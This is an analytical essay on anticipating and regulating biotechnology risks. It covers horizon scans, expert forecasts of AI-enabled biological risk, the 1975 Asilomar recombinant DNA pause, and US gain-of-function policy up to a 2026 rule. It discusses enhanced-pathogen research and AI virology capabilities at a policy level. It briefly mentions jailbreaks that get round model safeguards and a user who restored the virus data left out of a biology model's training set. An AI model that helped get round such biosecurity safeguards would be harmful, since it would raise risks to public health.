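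The 2017 bioengineering list has had a mixed record so far. The panel expected human genome editing to become relevant within five years. In a reprint of their scan, Kemp, Adam and colleagues (2024) note that the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of two girls with edited genomes in late 2018, about a year after the list appeared. The panel did less well with "platform" technologies, which let scientists adapt one system to many diseases. It expected their use against pandemics to be more than ten years away, but by May 2020, two and a half years after the list appeared, many of the COVID-19 vaccines in testing had come from platforms developed for influenza, SARS and Ebola.

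Nobody can strictly score this apparent error of timing, because the predicted dates could mean several things. Wintle and colleagues based the dates on "relevance", which they call a subjective and fuzzy measure that might depend on whether an issue was under way, established or at a tipping point. They also placed platforms in the last group partly because they expected the platforms' effects on society to be indirect.

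Critics say Delphi passes off opinion as systematic prediction and gives its results false precision. Kemp and colleagues reply that structured methods improve group judgement and that IDEA has done well against prediction markets. That comparison requires questions whose answers someone can later check, and whether an issue belongs on a list is not such a question. The evidence therefore supports using IDEA to make forecasts more than to choose topics. Both bioengineering panels did avoid some false precision by publishing their 20 issues unranked.

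Some scans have influenced budgets, whatever their accuracy. According to Wintle and colleagues, Britain's Natural Environment Research Council has used the conservation scans in its strategic planning, and a scan of Antarctic science has guided investment by national programmes. Deciding what to restrict is harder than deciding what to study, because it requires some idea of how likely and how serious the harm would be.

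### Experts repeating other experts

A British study, *Securing converged technologies* (Dwyer and Brough, 2025), raises doubts about whether experts can name new dangers. Dwyer and Brough asked 20 specialists, mostly in cyber security, which combinations of technologies would matter most in the next 10 to 15 years. In January and February 2025, they interviewed 16 of the specialists for about an hour each and held a three-hour workshop with the other four.

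The experts struggled to name any combination of technologies that others had not already identified, and were often reluctant to try. Many relied on published strategy documents, such as NATO's list of eight disruptive technologies. They named nine pairs, most often AI with quantum technologies, and nobody suggested a combination of three or more. They were even less confident about dates. Two cited DeepSeek's R1 model, released that January, as an example of how hard prediction is.

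Dwyer and Brough also report that every technology the experts named falls under one of NATO's eight headings. This is weaker evidence of copying than it seems, because the headings include "data" and "materials", and it would be hard to name a technology that fits under none of the eight. The sample was small, and all but one of the participants came from the researchers' network. Many of the questions also concerned fields outside the participants' expertise.

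The interviews tested what specialists can produce with little time and no structure. In the WHO and bioengineering scans, the experts had time to prepare, consulted colleagues and researched each other's proposals. The British results are a good reason to do all three. But the WHO also gave its global health panel summaries of earlier scans, which might have encouraged the same kind of borrowing. In the 2020 bioengineering scan, an average of 69% of the experts had already heard of each issue on the final list.

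Horizon scans thus seem better at spreading knowledge than at discovering anything. Spreading knowledge can still be valuable: before DeepSeek released R1, for example, a good scan could have told officials in Washington what AI researchers already knew. It would have helped much less with an idea that was new to everyone on the panel.

### Forecasts of AI and biological risk

Forecasts are easier to check than lists of topics. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reported the largest survey of its kind on whether AI would make biological attacks or accidents more likely. In the survey, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters" with strong records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths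 in 2028. They then estimated how that chance would change in 13 scenarios in which AI had gained a particular capability.

The median expert put the risk at 0.3% for the year, rising to 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* describes the test as 322 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory problems, written with the help of 57 virologists.

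Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. By the following winter, NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* reported that models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all outperformed human experts on the test. The forecast was at least five years too late, and because the survey had defined the event in advance, the participants could not attribute the error to differences in interpretation.

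The experts also thought that precautions would remove most of the added risk. In a scenario where AI enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus, the median risk rose to 1.25%. It fell back to 0.4% if AI companies kept their most advanced models proprietary and defended them against "jailbreaks" (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), and if companies that make DNA to order were legally required to screen customers and orders.

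The early arrival of the virology result doesn't prove that the true risk is now 1.5%. Experts who thought the capability was years away may have imagined a much more powerful AI when they answered, one that could help with every stage of making a weapon. The forecast for 2028 will also be almost impossible to evaluate. The usual measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. If there is no such epidemic in 2028, a forecast of 0.3% will score 0.000009 and a forecast of 1.5% will score 0.000225. Both scores are nearly perfect, so they will barely help anyone choose between the forecasts, even though one risk is five times the other.

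A laboratory trial offered a quicker check on the experts' judgement. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks and little instruction to try laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. All could use the internet, and a randomly chosen group could also use AI models available in summer 2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people, before the results came out, to predict how many novices would complete all three core tasks.

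| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters had expected AI to more than double the success rate, but it made no significant difference. About five people succeeded in one group and four in the other, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Superforecasters made the most accurate predictions and virologists the least accurate, perhaps because people who do this work every day forget how hard it is for a beginner, but the differences between the groups of forecasters were not statistically significant.

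The experts underestimated how soon AI would answer virologists' questions and overestimated how much it would help a beginner in a laboratory. A forum that tracked only test scores would have become more worried in 2025, while one that looked only at the laboratory trial would have become less worried.

The forecasters changed their minds only slightly. Three months later, Parry and colleagues told them the trial's results and asked 65 of them again about the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, with 26 forecasters lowering their estimates, 30 keeping them the same and nine raising them. The original estimates had varied widely, with a quarter of the forecasters putting the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more.

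The forecasters said they would change their estimates more if AI began to help novices. If a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median forecast of the risk would rise to 0.7%. A fivefold increase in the success rate would therefore roughly double or triple the forecast risk of an outbreak. The risk may rise less than the success rate partly because the question also covered accidental releases, many of which would come from trained scientists.

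Most of the forecasters expect progress to be slow. For a repeat of the trial with newer models, their median forecast for the group with AI was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Forecasters had already underestimated progress on the virology test by years, and repeating the trial would show whether they are also underestimating progress in laboratory work.

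## Asilomar and the pause on gene splicing

People who produce horizon scans and forecasts leave the decision to others. In July 1974, eleven American biologists went further by asking scientists everywhere to stop certain gene-splicing experiments until the field could meet to discuss the danger. Several of the eleven had helped to develop the technique. The meeting took place the following February at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. The day after it ended, a US government committee turned the meeting's conclusions into interim rules.

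### What gene splicing made possible

Gene splicing joins DNA from different organisms to make recombinant DNA. It relies on restriction enzymes, which cut DNA at particular points. In 1972 a student in Herbert Boyer's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, isolated one, EcoRI, and researchers at Stanford found that its cuts leave "sticky" ends. These ends will join to any DNA cut with the same enzyme, whatever species the DNA came from. A researcher can therefore insert a gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, and put the plasmid into a bacterium, which copies the new gene as it multiplies.

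By early 1973 Boyer and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had joined two plasmids that carried antibiotic resistance and put the combined plasmid into *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium. Soon afterwards, as Cohen recounts in *The Manipulation of Genes*, they and their colleagues put genes from an unrelated bacterium, and then from a toad, into *E. coli*.

The choice of *E. coli* caused much of the worry, because the species lives in the human intestine and swaps genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. If an engineered strain escaped, it might spread antibiotic resistance, the ability to make a toxin, or DNA from a virus that causes tumours.

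Donald Fredrickson, who ran the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) when it issued its gene-splicing guidelines in 1976, traces the first alarm to June 1971, before the technique was ready (*Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, 1991). That month the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist who planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*. Pollack objected, and Berg consulted other scientists and shelved this part of the work that autumn. Several million people had already received SV40 by accident in contaminated polio vaccine. A meeting in January 1973, also at Asilomar, found no sign that the virus had raised their cancer rate, but the evidence was thin.

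### From a letter to a pause

In June 1973 Boyer described the new results at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, an informal research meeting in New Hampshire. Two scientists asked the chairs for a discussion of the hazards. On the last morning, within about half an hour, the participants voted to alert the National Academy of Sciences. The chairs, Singer and Soll (1973), wrote to the academy's president that the methods might create new kinds of virus "with biological activity of unpredictable nature" and asked for a committee to study the problem. *Science* published their letter that September.

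The academy chose Berg to lead the committee. At its one-day meeting in April 1974, according to Berg, Norton Zinder said that if the members had "any guts at all" they would tell people not to do the experiments. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked for a voluntary halt to two types:

- making new plasmids that could give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins they did not already have, or new combinations of resistance;
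- joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

The signatories, who included Boyer and Cohen, wanted scientists to weigh other work with animal DNA carefully but did not ask them to stop it. They also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early in 1975. They admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the pause would delay worthwhile research.

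Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, responded with a 16-page memorandum that promised to comply and argued for tighter restrictions. He sent out hundreds of copies. Ephraim Anderson, who had dealt with outbreaks of intestinal infection in Britain, wished the committee had written "less pompously". A word missing from the version in *Nature* had made it look as though the committee had banned his long-running research.

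### Who met at Asilomar

The *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, records 155 participants: 83 from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 from the press. The scientists were people chosen by the session chairs, those doing or planning gene splicing, and experts on its hazards. Berg settled the final list. The journalists had to agree not to publish anything until the conference ended.

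A few lawyers attended the conference, but nobody represented the public, and the French biologist Philippe Kourilsky later regretted the absence of ecologists. On the third morning, participants received an open letter from Science for the People, a group of critical scientists who wanted the pause to continue until the public had a say. The conference never formally discussed the letter.

The organisers limited the agenda to safety. Working groups had prepared recommendations on plasmids and bacterial viruses, on animal viruses, and on DNA from more complex organisms. David Baltimore told participants at the opening that the hazards mattered more than the benefits. Law and ethics came up mainly in an evening session just before the final day, when a panel of lawyers explained negligence and liability. One suggested that the Secretary of Labor might end up with final authority over the experiments.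 Fredrickson thinks this made the scientists more determined to agree on something themselves. Alexander Capron, another of the lawyers, similarly says in Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025) that the panel warned that less well-informed people would step in if the scientists were not careful.

The organising committee stayed up that night to draft a statement. The next morning Berg hoped to avoid a series of votes, but Sydney Brenner of Cambridge proposed a vote on the words "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over". An overwhelming majority agreed. Only four or five people opposed the full statement, including Cohen, who protested that he could not support wording he had not seen, and James Watson, who had signed the call for a pause but now wanted it lifted without the restrictions. The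 organisers revised the text after everyone had gone home, so the near-unanimous vote showed support for the principles more than for the detailed rules.

### Matching experiments to containment

The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* divided experiments into four levels of risk. Every level required physical containment, which keeps organisms inside the laboratory. The higher levels also required biological containment, which makes the organisms unlikely to survive if they escape.

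| Risk | Typical experiment | Physical containment | Biological containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already swap genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | None required |
| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally swap genes | Restricted access, no sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, cabinets for work that makes aerosols | Safer strains once available |
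| Moderate | Putting DNA from animal viruses, mammals or birds into bacteria | Gloves, filtered vacuum lines, air pressure that draws air inwards | Strains and plasmids that multiply poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | Work that could make an organism severely harmful | Air locks, showers, treated air and waste | Rigorously tested strains and plasmids that can grow only in the laboratory |

Scientists were to put off a few experiments altogether, such as splicing DNA from highly dangerous pathogens or genes for toxins. They were also to put off growing cultures of more than ten litres if the organisms could make harmful products, a threshold any laboratory could check.

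Brenner had promoted biological containment at the conference, and it made agreement easier because it let work resume without expensive facilities for every experiment. If, to use invented numbers, one experiment in 1,000 lets bacteria escape and a weakened strain has one chance in a million of surviving outside, the two barriers together reduce the risk to one in a billion. As with the repeated screens in the Pentagon's study, this calculation holds only if the barriers fail independently. A technician who picks up the wrong tube, for example, might be working with a strain that nobody has weakened.

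The risk levels were largely guesswork. Mammalian DNA ranked as riskier than DNA from cold-blooded animals because it seemed more likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people. The organisers called the levels interim and expected to revise them up or down.

### A rule that could loosen

On 28 February 1975, the day after the conference, NIH's new advisory committee met for the first time and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. NIH published full guidelines in 1976. Imperiale and Casadevall note in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (2025) that the guidelines bind every institution that receives NIH money, and that private companies without it have complied voluntarily.

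Researchers first demonstrated gene splicing in early 1973, and the first published warning came that September. Rules followed in February 1975, about two years after the demonstration, at least for laboratories with federal funding. Pollack had objected before the demonstration, but only in a private call about one experiment.

The 1976 guidelines included a procedure for amending them. In 1977, participants at a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that there was no serious danger of turning the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* into an epidemic pathogen. NIH began to relax the rules substantially at the end of 1978. By 1995, when Berg and Singer looked back in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated, and good high schools taught them.

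Berg and Singer report that scientists had by then done millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health. A statistical rule of thumb is that if *n* independent trials produce no accident, one can be about 95% confident that the accident rate is below 3/*n*. A million safe experiments would therefore suggest a rate below three in a million. The estimate applies only to the kinds of experiment that scientists did, so it cannot show that the deferred ones would have been safe. Fredrickson argues that the later safety record should not be used to judge the conference, because nobody in 1975 could have known it.

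Scientists can accept a strict early rule more easily if it can be lifted when evidence shows the work is safe. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a restriction costs a laboratory $100,000 a year over a 20-year research programme. A permanent rule would cost $2 million. If there is a 90% chance that tests will clear the work after three years, the expected cost falls to $470,000 (90% of $300,000 plus 10% of $2 million). Scientists who are more confident that their work is harmless should therefore worry less about such a rule. However, they also have to believe that the authorities will loosen it. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg doubted this at Asilomar and feared that the recommendations would end up "crystallizing into legislation".

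Such a rule also needs somebody to collect the evidence. Fredrickson points out that the restrictions often covered the experiments that would have settled the question. The organisers also saw that molecular biologists did not usually study how bacteria survive in the wild, so they urged joint research with people who did. Without that kind of work, a temporary rule can easily become permanent through neglect.

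### Self-regulation and its critics

Admirers of Asilomar, including Berg and Singer, argue that everyone observed the pause, the rules started strict and loosened as knowledge grew, and the United States avoided restrictive national legislation.

The claim that everyone complied comes from two of the organisers, but Fredrickson's history mentions no breach either. The pause was easy to keep because it lasted seven months, covered two types of experiment and applied to a small field in which everybody knew who was doing what. The same community was worse at keeping an informal agreement that had no end date. From 1972, NIH shared certain risky viruses only with researchers who signed a promise to take precautions, and a number of them broke it.

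Critics object that the people who wanted to do the research also decided how dangerous it was. The Center for Genetics and Society carries an essay arguing that Asilomar's real legacy is this model of self-regulation, which other fields now copy, rather than its particular rules. Berg later wrote that the scientists had feared "crippling restrictions" if the public debated the issue, according to *Trust in Science*, an article on gene editing. There was also money at stake, because Cohen and Boyer had applied for a patent on their technique in 1974. Cobb (2025), a historian of genetics, writes in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* that their universities had kept the application secret and that Berg was horrified to learn of it a few weeks before the conference. Cobb thinks the whole effort would have looked self-serving if the news had come out.

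Despite these motives, the safety rules were, in hindsight, stricter than necessary. But excluding the public worked only briefly, and years of hearings, draft laws and angry town meetings followed. Distillations reports that when an interviewer asked Berg in 1977 whether he would speak up again, he was unsure. Some of the fear also proved misplaced, as Scheffler (2025) finds in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that local rules in the Boston area helped the biotechnology industry to operate there. The area now has the world's densest cluster of biotechnology companies.

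The conference also did not discuss the purposes of genetic engineering, such as altering human beings. Berg and Singer reply that this was deliberate, because time was short and such uses were still remote. That is reasonable for a four-day meeting about laboratory safety, but it would be a poor excuse for a standing body, which could have returned to the subject later.

Leaving out biological weapons is harder to defend, because the Soviet Union had recently begun a large secret programme to develop them. The organisers thought the new treaty banning such weapons had largely settled the subject. Cobb writes that members of the Soviet delegation at Asilomar were involved in the programme. At the end of the meeting, the delegation's spokesman said that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community.

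A debate on weapons would probably not have exposed the programme, since the delegates had strong reasons to keep quiet, and NIH had no authority over Soviet laboratories. But it might have made Western scientists and officials less confident that the treaty had solved the problem. Asilomar's rules addressed accidents, and a scientist who wanted to cause harm would not follow a rule to use strains that die outside the laboratory.

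### The 2025 anniversary meeting

In February 2025 about 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar for a summit on the future of biotechnology. The organisers tried to correct the narrowness of the 1975 meeting by inviting social scientists, campaigners, artists, Indigenous people and about 60 younger researchers. They also put biological weapons on the agenda, along with AI, synthetic cells, the release of engineered organisms, and public involvement. During the summit, critics still issued an open statement challenging the democratic legitimacy of anything it might propose, as GMWatch reported in *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025).

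The meeting covered too many subjects for a final vote. Working groups drafted what the organisers called "entreaties", and any that gained the support of 10% of attendees, or about 30 people, could be made public. The groups wrote nearly 30 drafts and 27 passed, so the rule screened out very little. It let a minority put forward a detailed proposal without weakening it to win wider support, but a government reading an entreaty cannot tell whether the other 90% agreed, objected or never read it.

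The published texts include a condemnation of biological weapons, a method for assessing the risks of releasing engineered organisms, and a call to reject the idea that mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules) is inevitable. Two entreaties on using biotechnology in conservation present both sides because their authors could not agree. The organisers had raised the subject of experiments that make viruses more dangerous, but participants hardly discussed it. They did not debate gene drives or editing human embryos.

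The entreaty on AI borrows most directly from 1975. It proposes restricting AI models for biology according to their risk, through "data access levels" modelled on the laboratory safety levels that grew out of the first conference. These restrictions would be hard to enforce. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* reports that the developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. Within a month of the model's publication, a user had put the missing data back and posted the altered model online.

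## Gain-of-function research from 2004 to 2026

The biologists who worried about gene splicing in 1973 had to create their own forum, but the United States already had one when scientists later worried about experiments that make pathogens more dangerous. An expert committee described the experiments in 2004, and the government set up a permanent board to advise on them. The first binding rule did not come until March 2012, after two laboratories had made a virus of the kind the committee had described.

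Scientists call much of this work gain-of-function research. *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, describes it as altering infectious agents or toxins so that they cause disease more readily, spread more easily or infect new hosts. Researchers do this to predict how viruses will evolve and to design vaccines.

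### The Fink report and its board

Gerald Fink, a geneticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, chaired the 2004 National Research Council committee. One of the committee's reasons for concern was an Australian experiment published in 2001. Researchers trying to make mice infertile had accidentally produced a mousepox virus that killed mice, including some they had vaccinated.

The Fink report named seven kinds of experiment that deserved review before they began. These experiments would make a vaccine ineffective, make a microbe resistant to useful drugs, make it more virulent or more transmissible, change which species it infects, help it escape detection, or turn it into a weapon. The committee wanted the local biosafety panels that already reviewed gene splicing to examine such proposals, with a national board to guide them.

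The government chartered the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) in March 2004, but the board did not meet until mid-2005. It could only give advice. It did not screen grant applications and could not stop an experiment.

The NSABB's first difficult case came that autumn, when two teams were about to publish the genetic sequence and reconstruction of the influenza virus behind the 1918 pandemic. Health officials asked the board for an opinion shortly before publication, when the virus had already been reconstructed, and the board supported publication. In 2007 the NSABB proposed a system for identifying such work earlier, in which scientists would assess their own projects and refer doubtful ones to a local committee. The government took almost five years to adopt a similar policy.

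### Two papers on bird flu

H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. In September 2011, Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam told a conference in Malta that his group had made an H5N1 virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which influenza researchers use as stand-ins for people. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had a similar result. NIH had helped fund both studies.

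The experiments fell under at least two of the Fink report's headings, transmissibility and host range, but the NSABB reviewed them only after the scientists had sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. In December 2011 it announced its unanimous recommendation that the journals publish the main conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. Officials were to find a way to give the full versions to people who needed them, such as those monitoring bird flu in Asia.

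The following month, leading influenza researchers announced a 60-day halt to this kind of work. According to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*, the halt lasted a year, until January 2013, to give the community time to discuss the risks. In February 2012, participants at a WHO meeting, mostly influenza specialists, favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

The NSABB met again at the end of March and reversed its advice. It voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's revised paper and 12 to 6 for full publication of Fouchier's. The revised papers made it clearer that the viruses were less lethal to ferrets than many people had believed, and the board heard that the details might help surveillance. It also learned that the government had no practical way to share the details selectively. Michael Osterholm, a board member, complained afterwards that the meeting's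 organisers had arranged the agenda and speakers to favour publication. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

The new evidence may well have justified the reversal, but the board had poor options both times. Before an experiment starts, a funder can refuse it, ask for a safer strain or require a different design. Once the paper is written, the virus already exists and editors, reviewers and colleagues have read the methods, so the only decision left is how many more people should read them.

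### Fourteen years of rules

On 29 March 2012, the day the NSABB began its second review, the government issued its first policy on dual-use research of concern. Agencies had to review research that could make an agent more lethal or more transmissible, and could require a plan to reduce the risk. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2012), the government could classify the research or end its funding if milder measures were inadequate. Further rules followed in 2013 for work on H5N1 and 14 other agents. In *New U.S. Rules Increase Oversight of H5N1 Studies, Other Risky Science*, Malakoff and Enserink (2013) call these rules a direct response to the dispute.

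The warning date is 2004, the capability date is September 2011 and the rule date is March 2012. Decision-makers had about seven years' notice before the capability appeared, then wrote a rule within six months, using advice available since 2007. The 2012 policy placed duties on federal agencies, and universities did not have to screen their own work until September 2015.

| Date | What the rule covered | What it did |
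|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | 15 listed agents, if the work could have one of seven effects | Required agencies to review the research they funded |
| September 2014 | The same agents and effects | Required institutions to screen their own research from 2015 |
| October 2014 | Work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or transmissible | Paused new federal funding |
| December 2017 | Enhanced pathogens that could cause a pandemic | Replaced the pause with a review before funding |
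| May 2024 | Broader categories, including threats to crops and livestock | Merged the two systems, with effect from May 2025 |
| May 2025 | "Dangerous gain-of-function research", by presidential order | Suspended funding until a new policy was ready |
| July 2026 | Any biological agent, if the work could have one of seven outcomes | Banned federal funding for the most dangerous work |

The 2014 pause followed a summer of accidents in federal laboratories. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to live anthrax, and forgotten vials of smallpox had turned up on the NIH campus. The NSABB had not met for almost two years when the pause began.

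During the pause, scientists disagreed about the risk. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that each year of work on virulent, transmissible influenza in one laboratory had between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. Fouchier estimated that his own research would start about one pandemic in 33 billion years, a risk more than three million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate. Lipsitch and Inglesby had started from accident rates at high-containment laboratories in general, while Fouchier accounted for the precautions at his laboratory in Rotterdam. With estimates this far apart, the result of a risk-benefit analysis depends mostly on which one the analyst accepts.

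NIH lifted the pause in December 2017. *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017) describes the replacement as an extra layer of review before a final decision on a grant. A panel from across the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) reviewed only the proposals that the funding agency chose to refer, and by 2021 it had considered three. HHS did not name the panel's members. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that HHS told other federal bodies about its higher-risk projects and their precautions but did not share this information more widely.

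COVID-19 exposed the weakness of letting the funder decide which studies to refer to the panel. NIH had paid for studies in Wuhan that altered bat viruses distantly related to the one that causes COVID-19, but it never referred those studies. It later said the studies fell outside the definition because nobody had shown that the original bat viruses infected people.

Concern about those studies helped produce the 2024 policy, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), although the final rules were narrower than those proposed a year earlier. ASCP's *White House Announces Tighter Regulations For Research On Dangerous Microbes And Toxins* (2024) reports that the policy replaced a short list of pathogens with broad categories. Experts quoted by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health called the rules the clearest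 in the world for such science, but wanted Congress to extend them to private research.

The policy never took effect as planned. On 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to start, President Trump ordered the White House science office to revise or replace it within 120 days. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) notes that institutions had already prepared to comply. Two days after the order, NIH withdrew its instructions for the policy and stopped accepting applications for dangerous gain-of-function research. According to a University of Maine summary, NIH's terms in June were to end support for such projects in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and to suspend the rest.

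The 120 days ran out on 2 September 2025, but the new policy is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. Gounder, in *Fauci hearing fact-check*, counts it as the sixth rewriting of the definition in thirteen years.

### From agents to outcomes

The United States Government (2026) calls its new policy a shift from a list-based approach to a risk-based one. The seven outcomes are not new, however. They closely follow the seven effects in the 2012 policy, and six of the Fink report's seven concerns are recognisable among them. The large change is that the 15 agents have gone. A project now comes under the policy if it could have one of these outcomes, whatever the organism, and "could result in significant negative societal consequences":

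- making the agent more harmful, which a footnote extends to creating mirror organisms;
- disrupting a beneficial immune response or the effectiveness of a vaccine;
- making the agent resistant to useful drugs or other interventions, or harder to detect;
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
- making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible to it;
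- creating or reconstructing an eradicated or extinct agent.

A list is quick to use because scientists know which organism they are working with, but it covers only organisms that somebody has thought to add. The 2012 list included no coronaviruses, although SARS had emerged a decade earlier. It also omitted mousepox, so it would not have covered the Australian experiment.

An outcome test would cover the mousepox experiment on paper, but the Australian team did not set out to defeat a vaccine and might honestly have reported beforehand that such a result was unlikely. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, says in 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*, that researchers often cannot predict a result, which is why they do the experiment. Under the 2026 policy, a scientist who gets a dangerous surprise must stop immediately and notify the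 institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. The organism already exists by then, so the rule can only limit what happens next.

Dropping the list also extends the policy to much ordinary microbiology. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that agencies fund 5,000 projects on microbes, of which 4% use a listed agent and 6% could produce one of the seven outcomes. If the two are unrelated, a rule that requires both covers 12 projects, while a rule based only on outcomes covers 300. The requirement of serious consequences for society should reduce that number, but applying it takes much more judgement. The policy's examples of such consequences include the loss of agricultural trade and a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, and an information hazard can also count.

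The suspensions under the 2025 order suggest how a broad definition can work in practice. 虎嗅网 reports that NIH paused 40 projects and that about half involved tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to antibiotics. Some of the other projects studied the antibodies that people make against deadly viruses and did not use pathogens directly.

### How the 2026 policy works

The policy divides risky work in two. It bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning work that seeks or achieves one of the seven outcomes, or has a substantial risk of doing so. "Potential" gain-of-function research, which might have such an outcome, can receive money after an outside review. The process has five steps:

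1. The lead scientist states in writing whether the proposal falls into either group. If it may do so, the scientist and a review committee at the institution, with at least five qualified members, make a first analysis of risks and benefits.
2. The funding agency checks the statement and looks for risks that the applicant missed.
3. If the agency is considering the project for funding, the scientist and the committee write a full assessment and a plan to change the experiment so that it stays outside the banned group.
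4. A single independent review body for the whole government examines these papers and makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days.
5. The agency decides. If it funds the work, the institution's committee checks compliance at least once a year.

Agencies can ask for a faster review, within 30 days, when the likely benefits exceed the risks and the work either responds to a declared emergency or is critical to national security.

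The review body may also audit up to 25% of the statements in which scientists report no concern. Even at that rate, random audits would miss three out of four false statements in a given year, so the policy relies on heavy penalties. An institution that violates the policy can lose its current federal funding and its eligibility for life-science grants for up to five years. Grant terms will also make compliance material to government payments under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses from someone who knowingly makes a false claim.

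NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, has argued that funders will no longer oversee themselves, which is partly true. The new body must publish its members' names, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest and report publicly each year. These requirements improve on the 2017 panel. But the funding agencies set the body up, government officials can be members, and it only makes recommendations. Oversight fully outside the department that funds the research would require an act of Congress, as Reason (2025) points out. GAO lists two bills from March 2025 that would have created an independent board, and another from February that would have barred research grants to institutions doing certain gain-of-function work.

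The boundary between banned and permitted research is also unclear. According to a footnote, readers should weigh any contribution to medical countermeasures against the possible harm, which is hard to reconcile with a ban on research that should not happen "in any circumstance". Potential gain-of-function research is permissible after review, but the policy's definition of a risk mitigation plan rules out using one to allow such research. On a generous reading, scientists must redesign the experiment until the danger is gone, but a cautious university lawyer might read the definition as a second ban.

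### Private money and computer models

The funding ban applies only to federal money. An institution that receives any federal life-science funding must screen all its research and report privately funded gain-of-function work to its main funding agency every year. The government only "strongly" encourages the institution to stop that work. A company with no federal grants has no duty to report. The government concedes in a footnote that a complete ban would need legislation.

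This gap matters more than it did for gene splicing in 1975, when almost all the relevant laboratories depended on public grants. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) report that wealthy cryptocurrency investors have funded pandemic research. The main exception to the gap is the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates who may hold or transfer certain pathogens and toxins, whoever funds the work. It covers only listed agents, so it has the same blind spots as the 2012 policy.

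Purely computational research is also outside the ban unless it involves a foreign entity of concern. A team may develop software that designs new biological agents, and the policy applies only when a proposal includes plans to make one. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* notes that the White House will instead convene a group to monitor the overlap between biology and artificial intelligence. There is a reasonable case for this exemption, because a design on a computer cannot infect anyone and many of the same tools design medicines. But the design can be sent to a laboratory that has no duty to ask permission because it receives no federal money.

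### Would a ban weaken pandemic preparedness?

The American Society for Microbiology says that shutting down the broad categories of research the policy covers "will impede our ability as a nation to address infectious disease threats". Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), Shahbaz Salehi, who directs infection prevention at a Californian hospital, argues that ending the funding undermines the country's main defence, because scientists need to study the most threatening pathogens before an outbreak.

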